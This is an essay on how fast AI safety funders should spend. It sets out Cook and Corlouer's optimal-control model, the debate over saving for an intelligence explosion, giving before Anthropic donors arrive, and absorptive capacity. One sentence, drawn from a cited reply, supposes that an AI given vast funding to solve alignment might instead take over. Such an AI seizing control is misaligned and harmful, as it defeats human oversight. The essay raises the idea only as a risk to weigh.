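Most AI safety grants pay for things that have to last until AGI arrives, such as research findings, trained people and contacts inside AI companies. The constant-hazard formula leaves this out, because it assumes a grant does good only in the year the funder makes it. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model around these lasting results and published it in October 2022 through the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes AI could bring. The model treats all AI safety funders as one and searches for the spending plan that gives AGI the best chance of going well. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%.

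### Money, research and influence

The model follows three stocks from year to year: money (*M*), research (*R*) and influence (*I*). Money grows at a rate *r* and shrinks with spending on research, *x*, and on influence, *y*:

yearly change in *M* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

The fund starts with $4 billion. Its growth includes money from new donors as well as investment returns, so Cook and Corlouer set it at 20% a year at first and had it slow over about ten years toward 8.5%, the historical return on large US stocks.

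Research covers the technical knowledge, skilled people and safe AI systems that would make AGI go well if safety-minded people fully controlled it. With Cook's guesses for the inputs, and money in millions of dollars,

yearly change in *R* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

The exponent 0.3 gives the same diminishing returns as a *σ* of 0.7 in the earlier formula, so $100 million a year buys about four units of research and $1 billion about eight. The last term means 3% of the research goes out of date each year. In the full model, research can also become cheaper or more expensive as more of it accumulates, but Cook couldn't tell which was more likely and set the effect to zero.

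Influence is how much control the safety community has over the way AGI gets built, whether through personal contacts or through legislation:

yearly change in *I* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Influence fades much faster than research, losing half its value in under three years, because the companies that listen to safety advocates today may not be the ones that build AGI. The *I*^0.3 term means that people who already have influence find it easier to gain more. The factor *c* is how much influence a given sum buys. Cook set it at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and expected that competition from other groups for the developers' attention would eventually lower it to 0.02, when influence would cost 50 times as much as in 2015.

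### From preparedness to success

The model combines research and influence into one number, preparedness (*S*):

*S* = (0.6*R*^0.3 + 0.4*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function. The weights set how much each stock matters, and the exponent sets how well one can replace the other. An exponent of 1 would make preparedness a weighted average of the two stocks, while a large negative exponent would make the scarcer stock the limit. At 0.3, a funder with research but no influence has only 18% of the preparedness it would have if its influence matched its research. Cook thought that AI safety was mainly a technical problem, but that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

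The chance that AGI goes well, *Q*, follows an S-shaped curve:

*Q* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The curve is steepest at *S*₀ and nearly flat when preparedness is very low or very high. Cook and Corlouer defined three levels of difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. They also made the curve less steep for harder cases, setting *l* to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. To reach an even chance, preparedness has to rise from its 2022 level by about 5 units in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

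The funder tries to maximize

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the forecast for AGI's arrival. In words, the model takes each possible date, multiplies the probability of AGI on that date by the chance of success given how prepared people would be, and adds up the results. The 2% discount allows for other catastrophes that might make the work irrelevant. Unlike in Dickens's 2021 model, money left over after AGI counts for nothing, which favors fast spending. Cook has since written that capital will most likely be useless after AGI and that donors should give more aggressively.

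### How the model finds the best schedule

There are far too many possible plans to try each one and compare the results, so Cook and Corlouer used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for steering a system over time. It values one more unit of each stock, at every date, by how much that unit would add to *U*.

Along the best path, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved must all be worth the same. If they weren't, the funder could do better by moving money between them. For research, this gives

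*x*^0.7 = 0.3 × (value of a unit of research ÷ value of a million dollars)

When research becomes twice as valuable relative to money, the funder should spend about 2.7 times as much on it.

The two values change over time for different reasons. If capital grows by 20% a year, a dollar today is worth 20% more than a dollar received a year from now, so the value of a dollar falls at the growth rate. The value of a unit of research depends on every later date when AGI might arrive. For each date, the model multiplies the probability of AGI by the improvement in the chance of success and by the share of the research that would still be useful. The value of research drops as the most likely dates pass.

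The best spending plan depends on the value of research, which depends on how much research there will be, which in turn depends on the plan. The computer therefore has to solve for the whole path at once. The path must begin with the known starting stocks and end with no money left and no value in further research or influence. The computer starts with a trial path, checks it against these conditions and adjusts it until it meets them. This method can settle on a plan that beats all similar plans but isn't the best overall. Cook and Corlouer ran extra searches to reduce that risk but could not rule it out.

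### The recommended rates

The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show the gain in *U* compared with spending 4% a year forever, half on research and half on influence.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
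| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

The post gives the last rate as 6.5% elsewhere, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. In every case, about half the money goes to research and half to influence.

The gains are relative, so with the post's default inputs, where *U* is about 32%, a 15% improvement adds roughly four percentage points to the chance of success. That would be a very large gain from changing only the timing of grants. The gains are smaller, generally 5% to 15%, over a funder that keeps its capital constant by spending only its investment growth.

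These rates are far higher than the constant-hazard formula gives, which is about 11% a year for a median AGI date eight years away and the same 2% discount rate. The rising price of influence is probably one reason. But a high spending rate doesn't always shrink the fund. Capital in the model grows by about 14% a year on average between 2022 and 2030, so a funder that followed the 12% schedule would have at least as much money in 2030 as in 2022.

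The estimate that funders were spending at most 3% also rests on an assumption. Open Philanthropy gave about $80 million to AI risk work in 2021, from capital of some $17.8 billion for all causes. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of this capital was for AI, which gives a rate of at most just under 3%. If the donors had intended only a twelfth for AI, the rate would have been more than 5%.

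In November 2022 Cook gave nearly every input a range of values instead of a single guess. The best fixed rate across all of those possibilities was 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% until then and 6% afterward. Cook warned that the analysis used few samples. It also allowed for some spending after a last-minute warning of AGI, which Cook expected to lower the rates. Still, this version is the better guide for a funder who doesn't trust any single set of inputs, and it supports a much smaller increase than the table does.

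Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which a community can either build up its capacity (money, skills, people and trust) or "crunch", which means using it up on urgent work that soon loses its value. At first, the community should crunch with no more than about 3% of its capacity a year if the median AGI forecast is 2040 or 2050, and with 5% to 10% if it is 2030.

### Difficulty, wealth and warnings

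If the problem is harder, the funder should spend faster with a 2030 median and slower with a 2040 or 2050 median. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. In the hard case, an extra unit of preparedness is worth about 6.5 times as much at the middle of the curve as at the start, so scattered effort achieves little and the funder should concentrate its spending near the likeliest dates. Those dates are close if the median is 2030, while a 2050 median leaves time for the money to grow first. In the easy case, an extra unit is worth only 1.3 times as much at the middle, so concentrating spending helps less.

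Starting wealth matters for the same reason. In this model, a funder with $40 billion spends a much larger share of its capital each year than one with $400 million, because it can afford to go straight to the steep part of the curve, while the poorer one has to save first. Under the constant-hazard formula with logarithmic returns, both would spend the same share. Cook and Corlouer found that starting with ten times the money raises *U* from 32% to 67%, and starting with a tenth of it cuts *U* to 9%.

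In the model, a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save for the chance that it comes late on the grounds that nothing can be done in time if it comes early. Saving is the best plan in one example, where the chance of success is only 0.1% at first but would rise steeply after a few decades of work. The example also assumes a low discount rate and that research can largely replace influence, which would be expensive by then. Conversely, a funder whose median date for AGI is 2050 should spend heavily at once if influence is essential and its price is rising fast. To set a budget, a funder needs to know both how likely a timeline is and how much they could achieve if it turned out to be true, a distinction that Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) draws.

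The main results assume that AGI arrives without notice, but the model can include a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn that AGI is a few months away and can quickly spend some of their money. Being able to spend 10% of their money over six months raises *U* by 36%. Surprisingly, when the model includes a fire alarm, it is optimal for funders to spend more beforehand rather than save for the alarm.

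Cook and Corlouer suspected that an alarm works like extra wealth, because last-minute work moves the funder up the S-shaped curve, where each earlier unit of preparedness is worth more. The result also depends on Cook's guess that only a few researchers inside AI companies would have the access needed for useful work after the alarm, so money would make little difference. In the model, a funder with a tenth as much to spend after the alarm still gets 89% as much research, so it loses little by having spent most of its money earlier. If money would be more useful in the final months, the case for saving is stronger than this result suggests.

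Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend faster if research gets easier to divide among many people as it accumulates, which makes sense. But they also found that funders should spend faster if research gets harder to divide, which they couldn't explain and left for later work.

### What a better forecast is worth

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to work out how much a funder gains from having the right forecast. Cook compared two forecasts: a short one with a median of 2027, and one from the prediction site Metaculus with a median of 2039.

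| Forecast that is right | *U* with a plan for the other forecast | *U* with the right plan | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short (2027) | 17.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
| Longer (2039) | 12.7% | 17.2% | 35% |

The post's summary rounds the larger gain to 40% and swaps the two gains. In the table, mistakenly planning for short timelines does more harm than mistakenly planning for long ones. A funder who wrongly expects AGI in 2027 spends money that could have grown for another decade.

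Both gains are for a funder who goes from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other, which few people do. Cook found little or no benefit from changing the plan after a shift of less than ten percentage points, and a funder who went from 40% to 60% confidence in the short forecast would also gain very little. An even mix of the two forecasts gives a median of 2030 and a one in four chance that AGI comes after 2041, so a plan for the mix already covers a wide range of dates.

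This weakens the case for paying a lot to refine a forecast before setting a budget. Cook also thought that funders were spending too little even for the longer forecast, so they could safely speed up before knowing which forecast was right. But Cook has named AI timelines as the main crux, and would almost certainly want funders to spend less if AGI were more likely than not to arrive after 2100.

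### Guessed inputs and missing parts

The model has about 40 inputs that users can set. Cook spent at least five minutes on each published guess for these inputs, but sometimes no more, and Corlouer did not necessarily endorse the guesses. Many of them are very wide ranges. For example, Cook was 90% confident that the starting capital was between $1 billion and $15 billion, and that its growth rate was between 5% and 40% a year.

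The guesses about money were out of date within weeks, when FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, accounted for $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as available to effective altruist donors. The 20% growth rate came from comparing the full total with $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the total is $15.3 billion, and the same comparison gives growth of only about 6% a year.

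Cook and Corlouer tested a case with 5% growth, which they called "highly pessimistic". The best spending schedule in that case was slower than in their main results but still faster than actual spending. Halving the starting capital, which is roughly what FTX's collapse did, lowers *U* from 32% to 22% and also lowers the best spending rate. The collapse therefore changed the figures in the table more than it weakened the conclusion that funders were spending too slowly.

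Cook and Corlouer considered the lack of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. In the model, only the funder's money produces safety research, but in reality universities and AI companies produce some too. Leaving outsiders out is harmless if they do very little, and the funder's schedule hardly matters if they do nearly everything. The cases in between are harder, because the funder might hold back if others will do the work later, or hurry to pay for work that would help them.

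The model also assumes that grants can't delay AGI, so a successful campaign to slow AI development would only add to influence. In the model, extra spending always helps at least a little, because *x*^0.3 never stops rising. A real field can run out of good projects, and too much money might do harm by rewarding bad ones.

### Trammell's criticisms

Trammell, whose work on patient giving Cook and Corlouer had drawn on, sent several pages of comments. He thought their general approach was right for someone who could allocate the whole field's budget. But a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, which makes the problem a game between funders and much harder to solve. Trammell's own work treated it as a game, which is partly why he reached different conclusions.

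Cook called this a fair point. The project had started by looking at funding for work on s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale, where there was almost only one large funder. Funding to prevent an AI catastrophe in general was less concentrated. Cook still thought treating it as one fund worked well enough, because the funders shared a goal.

Trammell also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. He gave the fire alarm as an example, because the value of money before and after the alarm depends on the units, which shouldn't affect what a funder ought to do. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Ignoring the model's other terms, if money is in millions, spending $400 million a year produces 6.0 units of research a year before the alarm and 1.3 after it. If money is in billions, the same spending produces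 0.76 units before and 0.96 after, so waiting looks better.

Cook replied that this error doesn't affect the main results, which assume no alarm, and that the reversal doesn't occur for amounts in the billions. Cook proposed using the same exponent before and after the alarm and multiplying the later returns by a constant, but had still not computed corrected results by the time of a later comment. Cook also conceded that if there were many good ways to spend money after an alarm, the main results would probably recommend spending too fast. This concession is hard to reconcile with the published finding that an alarm raises spending beforehand, so funders shouldn't rely on that finding until somebody reruns the model.

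### The inputs in late 2026

Several inputs have changed since 2022, and most of the changes point toward faster spending.

| Input | Value in 2022 | Change by late 2026 | Effect on the best rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median AGI date | 2030, 2040 or 2050 | Several forecasters now say 2027 to the early 2030s | Faster |
| Starting capital | $4 billion | Fell with FTX, then rose with AI and technology shares | Faster, if now above $4 billion |
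| Growth of capital | 20% a year, slowing to 8.5% | Large new fortunes in AI companies, with volatile share prices | Faster if growth stays high |
| Returns to larger budgets | Doubling research spending buys 23% more | More organizations can use very large grants | Somewhat faster |
| Price of influence | 1.7 times its 2015 level | Probably much higher | Faster if still rising, slower if most of the rise is over |
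| Outside research | None | AI companies employ many safety researchers | Unclear |

The median AGI date is probably the most important input. When the model came out, a 2030 median was eight years away, and the optimal spending rate for it was 25% to 35% a year. A funder who now expects AGI in 2031 has about five years, which suggests a rate at least that high if the other inputs stay the same. The 4% to 6% that Cook found when varying nearly every input is too low for such a funder because it averages over much longer timelines.

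Funders have also sped up, so the model no longer shows that they are too slow. They expect to give $1.5 billion or more in 2026, which is about 30% of the capital meant for AI safety if that capital is $5 billion, and about 10% if it is $15 billion, the top of Cook's 2022 range. Counting money that new donors have promised but can't yet give would lower the rate further.

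## Save for a period of rapid AI progress, or give before other donors arrive?

The best spending rate in Cook and Corlouer's model is high partly because money left over when AGI arrives has no value in the model. If a dollar could do more good around the time AGI arrives than it does now, a donor who expects AGI in three years should keep most of the money until then. In the summer of 2026, people who all took short timelines seriously still disagreed about whether a large donor should give away 5% or as much as 50% of their money before 2030.

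### The case for saving

Philosopher Will MacAskill, who helped start the effective altruism movement, and Tom Davidson, now his colleague at the research group Forethought, made the case for saving. They discussed it as early-stage research in a July Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*

An "intelligence explosion" is a period when AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. MacAskill and Davidson think a philanthropist who expects one should also expect investment returns of plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because market prices don't seem to reflect it. They argue that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline for spending and should spend most of their money during the explosion, when they could pay AI systems to do work that now requires people.

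Suppose $1 million pays for three researchers for a year. If the money grows tenfold, and AI systems can then do the same research at 1% of the cost, it will pay for 3,000 researcher-years. A funder could spend these on biodefense, computer security, or the study of what goes on inside AI models. AI researchers would also be well suited to some neglected subjects, such as population ethics, that require little besides thinking. Hiring would no longer limit how fast an organization could grow. Funders who adapted faster than large institutions might find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

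MacAskill and Davidson also discussed weaknesses in the argument for waiting. New donors might fund the best projects first, a rush of spending might attract grifters, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities to do good. Donors' values could also drift while they wait, but they could guard against this by giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because a small donor can put everything into a few excellent projects, while a billionaire soon runs out of excellent projects to fund.

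The investment returns are hard to reconcile with very short timelines. To grow tenfold between mid-2026 and the end of 2029, an investment has to nearly double every year. Some AI companies are also already very large. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market in November worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Ten times that would be more than three times the value of Apple, the world's most valuable company, and 100 times would exceed the world's yearly economic output. Such growth might happen during an intelligence explosion, but a donor who wanted to spend at its start would have to sell before most of the gains.

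### The reply

MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a post for the funding platform Manifund, recommended 30% to 50% instead.

Those percentages cover nearly three and a half years. Spread evenly, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% of the starting sum a year, and the reply's is between 9% and 15%. The 15% is close to the 14% that the constant-hazard formula gives for a five-year median. Even the people arguing for faster spending would therefore keep at least half of the money for 2030 or later.

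The post's main argument is that other donors will get richer too, because most people who expect an intelligence explosion and plan to give already own AI shares. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits, the $1 billion grows to $10 billion. But other donors have $100 billion a year that they have not yet started giving, all in AI stocks, and that also grows tenfold. The donor's $10 billion is then about 1% of a total of roughly $1 trillion a year.

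The post assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding. On that assumption, waiting is better only if a given share matters about 50 times as much during the explosion as it does now. The tenfold growth doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies everyone's money equally. The donor's share shrinks because other people will by then be able to give money that they can't give now.

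The example probably exaggerates how much of that money would go to AI safety. A donor of $1 billion could supply half the funding in a small field such as AI safety, but $100 billion a year is a high estimate of new giving to all causes. If a tenth of it went to AI safety, the donor who waited would supply 9% of the field's money instead of 1%. Waiting would then be better if a given share of funding mattered about five and a half times as much later as it does now, which someone who agrees with MacAskill could easily believe.

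For a gift too small to change a field's total much, the comparison depends on four numbers. Waiting does more good if

*p* × *G* × *q* > *F*^*σ*

where *p* is the chance that the money is still useful later, *G* is how many times the investment grows, and *F* is how many times the field's yearly funding grows. The number *q* is how much more a dollar would achieve later if the field's funding had stayed the same, and *σ* again measures how quickly extra dollars lose value. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changes, the investment has to grow faster than the field's funding. If funding grows tenfold, a *σ* of 0.7 lowers the investment growth needed from tenfold to fivefold. A 50% chance that the money becomes useless doubles either figure.

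The reply also argues that grants made now create better opportunities one to five years later, because new organizations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and funders learn from seeing which grants worked. MacAskill partly agrees, saying that spending that helps donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time will often look best. The reply responds that ordinary grants to good organizations already do much of this.

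The two sides also disagree about how much donors can usefully spend today. MacAskill put current opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The reply cites the $20 billion it expected to be spent on the 2026 US elections, and argues that wise government leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. The election figure shows that politics can absorb a lot of money, but not that more money would produce wiser leaders.

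Another risk, according to the reply, is that humans may already have lost influence by the time AI can fully replace their labor. A donor who then gives an AI system hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) may instead be helping AI take over.

### Giving before the new donors arrive

Donors can have reason to give early even without an intelligence explosion. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) argued that many Anthropic employees share his outlook on charity and might soon be able to give billions of dollars. Kaufman runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new pandemics early, and knew from experience that programs take time to grow. He usually gives 50% of his income, but in December 2025 he was considering drawing on his savings to give more.

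He imagined that other people would give his favorite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that he had $200,000 to give. He could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years, so the choice affects only the second $100,000. That money would increase the charity's funding by 9% this year but by 1% next year. With logarithmic returns, the second $100,000 would do about nine times as much good this year, so his savings would have to grow roughly ninefold in 12 months to make waiting worthwhile.

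When a reader asked how quickly extra dollars lose value, Kaufman answered that his argument was mainly about smoother funding. Smoother funding is also one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending before other donors can. Kaufman regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

The argument applies only to causes that the new donors will support. A commenter on Kaufman's post suggested that Anthropic's stock market listing probably wouldn't help Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, but might bring a lot of money to interpretability research. A donor to Pause AI would therefore have less reason to give before Anthropic's employees start donating. Kaufman acknowledged that they might prefer other causes, that the listing could take years and that Anthropic could fail.

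Events have mostly supported him so far. When he wrote, people were discussing a $300 billion valuation for Anthropic, and the median listing date on a prediction market was June 2027. One commenter put the chance of a listing by the end of 2028 at only 30%. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at several times the $300 billion valuation. AI safety funding is also on course to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, although Coefficient Giving accounts for much of the increase and the Anthropic money has barely begun to arrive.

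For a donor with ordinary savings, giving in December 2025 was probably better than waiting, since few investments tripled over the following year. Anthropic's value, however, rose nearly sixfold. Its share price rose somewhat less because the company issued new shares, but it may still have outpaced the field's funding. A donor who already owned Anthropic shares may therefore have gained by waiting, provided they can sell before the field's funding catches up. This makes Kaufman's argument stronger for donors who don't own AI shares.

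### How big the wave might be

The best-known estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up three pools of money at May 2026 valuations.

| Source | Her assumption | Philanthropic assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850B | $220B |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900B | $90B |
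| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate of $20B to $40B, raised because the company's value had grown | $60B |

If the owners of this $370 billion give 10% of it a year, they give $37 billion. If both companies double in value and the owners give 15%, they give $111 billion, which she rounds to $100 billion. For comparison, total US charitable giving is about $600 billion a year.

Anthropic already accounts for much of that doubling. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares, which Ransohoff did not count, would be worth about $75 billion. But the money is not secure. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, noted that the size of the gifts will depend on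 the share price.

Alexander Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, discussed the estimate in July at an event held by *Asterisk*, a magazine that Coefficient Giving helps fund. In *Asterisk*'s *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger said that about $400 billion in assets and a 10% giving rate were reasonable rough figures. He thought the range of outcomes was much wider than a single estimate suggests, because the money depends on two volatile companies and nobody has seen a surge like it.

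Reich thought Ransohoff's estimate could be far too high or far too low. Wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, even during earlier public efforts to get them to give more. Many new donors will use donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich pointed out that some accounts can still pay out almost nothing for a lifetime. But new donors who expect AGI to bring abundance soon have a strong reason to give quickly.

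Other philanthropy professionals expect the lower rates. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, who says the very rich give about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could name only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who have consistently given 10% or more.

A rate based on personal wealth is probably too low for money already in charitable accounts, and it does not apply to a foundation. Berger suspects that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually have to pay out 5% a year, as private foundations do. If it did, and the Anthropic donors gave 1.2%, the total on Ransohoff's figures would be about $13 billion a year. Most of the gap between $13 billion and $37 billion comes from different assumptions about donors' behavior, since the assets are the same.

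If a tenth of the new money goes to AI safety, which is only a guess, the field would gain between $1.3 billion and $11 billion a year. Funders already expect to give $1.5 billion or more in 2026, so the field's funding would nearly double in the low case and grow about eightfold in the high one. Even in the low case, donors with cash would have a reason to give before the others arrive.

Berger also said that donors with liquid money should probably try to spend faster. Coefficient Giving was already doing this, so his advice is not independent evidence. But if AGI arrives before the new donors can give, today's donors will have to pay for nearly all the preparation, which further strengthens the case for spending now.

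### Selling or holding AI company shares

People who own shares in AI companies can't always choose when to give. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Employees can sometimes sell shares before their company lists on the stock market, as OpenAI employees did when they sold $6.6 billion worth.

Once Anthropic employees can donate or sell their shares, they have to decide whether to do either and when to make grants. An employee can move shares into a donor-advised fund without paying capital gains tax. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts by as much as 3-to-1, so a gift of $1 million can put up to $4 million toward charity. But the fund can then keep the money invested for years. It also cannot pay for election campaigns, so an employee who agrees with the reply about the importance of elections would need to keep some money outside the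 fund to support them.

People who hold AI shares and plan to give to AI safety take a risk that other investors don't. If the shares soar, other donors will be rich too and each dollar will matter less. If the shares collapse, AI safety will be short of money just when these shareholders have little to give.

For example, suppose AI shares are equally likely to grow tenfold or lose 80% of their value, and the field's funding changes in the same proportion. With logarithmic returns, a dollar kept in AI shares does 1 unit of good in either case, the same as a dollar given today. If a donor instead sells the shares and holds an asset that keeps its value, each dollar does 0.1 units of good in the boom, when funding is plentiful, and 5 in the crash, when it is scarce. The average is 2.55 units, so selling is the better way to save.

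The main argument for holding AI shares is that money may be needed most in the boom, when AI is advancing fastest and the danger is greatest. In the example, the shares are the better choice if the work a dollar funds is more than about 4.4 times as important in the boom, apart from the effect of other donors' money. MacAskill and Davidson's argument implies it could be. Selling at least some shares makes sense for anyone who thinks AI would be nearly as dangerous after a market crash, even if they don't want to make grants yet.

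### The fall in AI stocks

AI shares fell sharply in the last months of 2026. On November 5, after midterm voters backed limits on data centers, the Nasdaq entered a correction, or a fall of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2% during the day (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Investors also worried about how companies would pay for data centers and whether the spending would earn enough.

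Prices fell again later in the month. The Nasdaq 100 dropped more than 4% on November 25, according to the Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). On December 4, Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years and Nvidia fell nearly 8%. Reports that day put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months and almost 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

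Anthropic's shares soon stopped following the others. They fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing, below the $83 offer price, then closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The rise from that low added about $44 billion to the value of the shares that the founders have pledged, almost 30 times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. On December 4, Anthropic rose more than 4% to another record while the chip index fell 6.4%, the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026).

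A two-month fall is weak evidence about returns over several years, so it doesn't refute MacAskill and Davidson. But it shows that a donor can be right about AI progress and still lose money on AI shares. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines five days after the November 5 sell-off. Nvidia's drop on December 4 came with the news that it would file its quarterly report late, which has little to do with when AGI will arrive. Some of the other causes do affect timelines. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk, which might slow AI progress too.

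Savers' returns also depend on which AI companies they own. Donors who owned chip makers and donors who owned Anthropic had very different returns in the autumn. A saver who wants a tenfold return has to pick the right companies, because spreading the money would probably lower the return. One reader of Manifund's reply objected that if such high returns were easy to get, the people who knew how should start a trading firm. A donor who wanted a safer investment could have bought two-year US government bonds in early December and earned about 4.8% a year, far below the rate at which AI safety funding is likely to grow.

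The fall had not obviously slowed the largest donors. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures announced their $3.5 billion commitment to global health in November, in the middle of it. But they may have decided on the amount earlier, so their grants over the next year will be better evidence.

### What would settle the disagreement

The easiest question to check is whether AI investments will outgrow AI safety funding. Anyone can compare the yearly return on AI shares with the growth in AI safety grants, using a list such as Manifund's. The first informative results should come after next spring, when Anthropic's employees can sell shares. If most of their money stays in donor-advised funds or goes to other causes, AI safety will remain short of money and a saved dollar will keep more of its value.

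Funders can also test whether AI systems are ready to replace the people they pay. They could give the same research problem to a human team and to AI systems with a human supervisor, then have outside experts compare the results. MacAskill worries that his argument could fail if learning to give well requires a series of real-world steps that no amount of AI labor can speed up. A commenter on Carol N's post listed work with long lead times, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Funders who want results from such work before AGI have to pay for it early, however cheap research becomes.

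It is harder to tell whether donors will have time to act. A three-year transition, as in Davidson's earlier model, would leave a funder time to make grants and learn from some of them. If the transition takes six months, most of the saved money may arrive too late. Regularly measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would give some warning, but a funder who waited for a clear signal would still need staff and grantees ready to use the money.

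Part of the disagreement is about values, which no measurement will settle. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in another comment on the post, thinks money saved for the explosion will have far less impact, because by then humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N traced the difference to the two sides' priorities. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some futures are so much better than others that aiming for the best matters more than preventing extinction. Donors who agree can expect to find important uses for their money after the most dangerous period has begun, but those who mainly want to prevent extinction have to spend it while they can still affect whether people survive.

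## How much money the field can use in a year

A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can use well in a year. In AI safety, this has often been less than donors wanted to give. Shorter AGI timelines widen the gap because they increase the amount donors want to spend this year without increasing the number of people who can use it.

How much money the field can use in a year depends on having projects worth funding, people able to run them and grantmakers to evaluate them. A new organization also needs time to hire, do some work and earn trust, and extra money speeds this up only a little.

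The tightest limit determines how much a field can spend in a year. Suppose a field has $1 billion, projects that could use $600 million, managers who can run $400 million worth of those projects, and ten grantmakers who can each investigate $30 million in grants a year. It will spend $300 million. Hiring three more grantmakers adds $90 million, but a fourth adds only $10 million because the field then needs more managers.

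Apollo Research, a successful organization, started in May 2023 with eight people and now has around 40, according to Manifund. That is growth of about 70% a year. At that pace, a group of eight that started today would have about 23 people in two years. Earning trust can take longer than hiring. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post by somebody who works on AI safety policy and communications, argues that some organizations ideally need years to build a record that policymakers, journalists or AI companies will respect.

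### The funding overhang

In *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the causes effective altruists support, including $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna and $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX. Together, the donors were giving about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the committed money. By Todd's rough figures, that money had grown 37% a year since 2015, while annual giving had grown only 21% a year.

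Todd called the result a "funding overhang", meaning that donors had committed more money than the causes could currently use. He saw it mainly in longtermist work and in building the movement, and less clearly in global health. He illustrated it with an imagined movement of 7,500 people in which donors employ 30% at $100,000 each, which would cost $225 million a year. A $50 billion fund could pay out 2%, or $1 billion, every year forever, so $775 million a year would go unspent.

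The 2% payout is for money that has to last forever. To use up $50 billion in five years, at a 5% return, a donor would have to spend about $11.5 billion a year, more than 50 times that payroll. Todd made the same point in a footnote. A shortage of people matters more when the work is more urgent, while a patient donor can stay invested.

He thought the movement lacked researchers who could think of large projects, managers who could run them and grantmakers who could evaluate them. He would typically have valued one more person who was a good fit for such a role as highly as a new donor giving more than $3 million a year, and often as highly as one giving more than $10 million. AI safety was at a particular disadvantage because its funders had to create a profession, while biosecurity funders could hire from an existing one.

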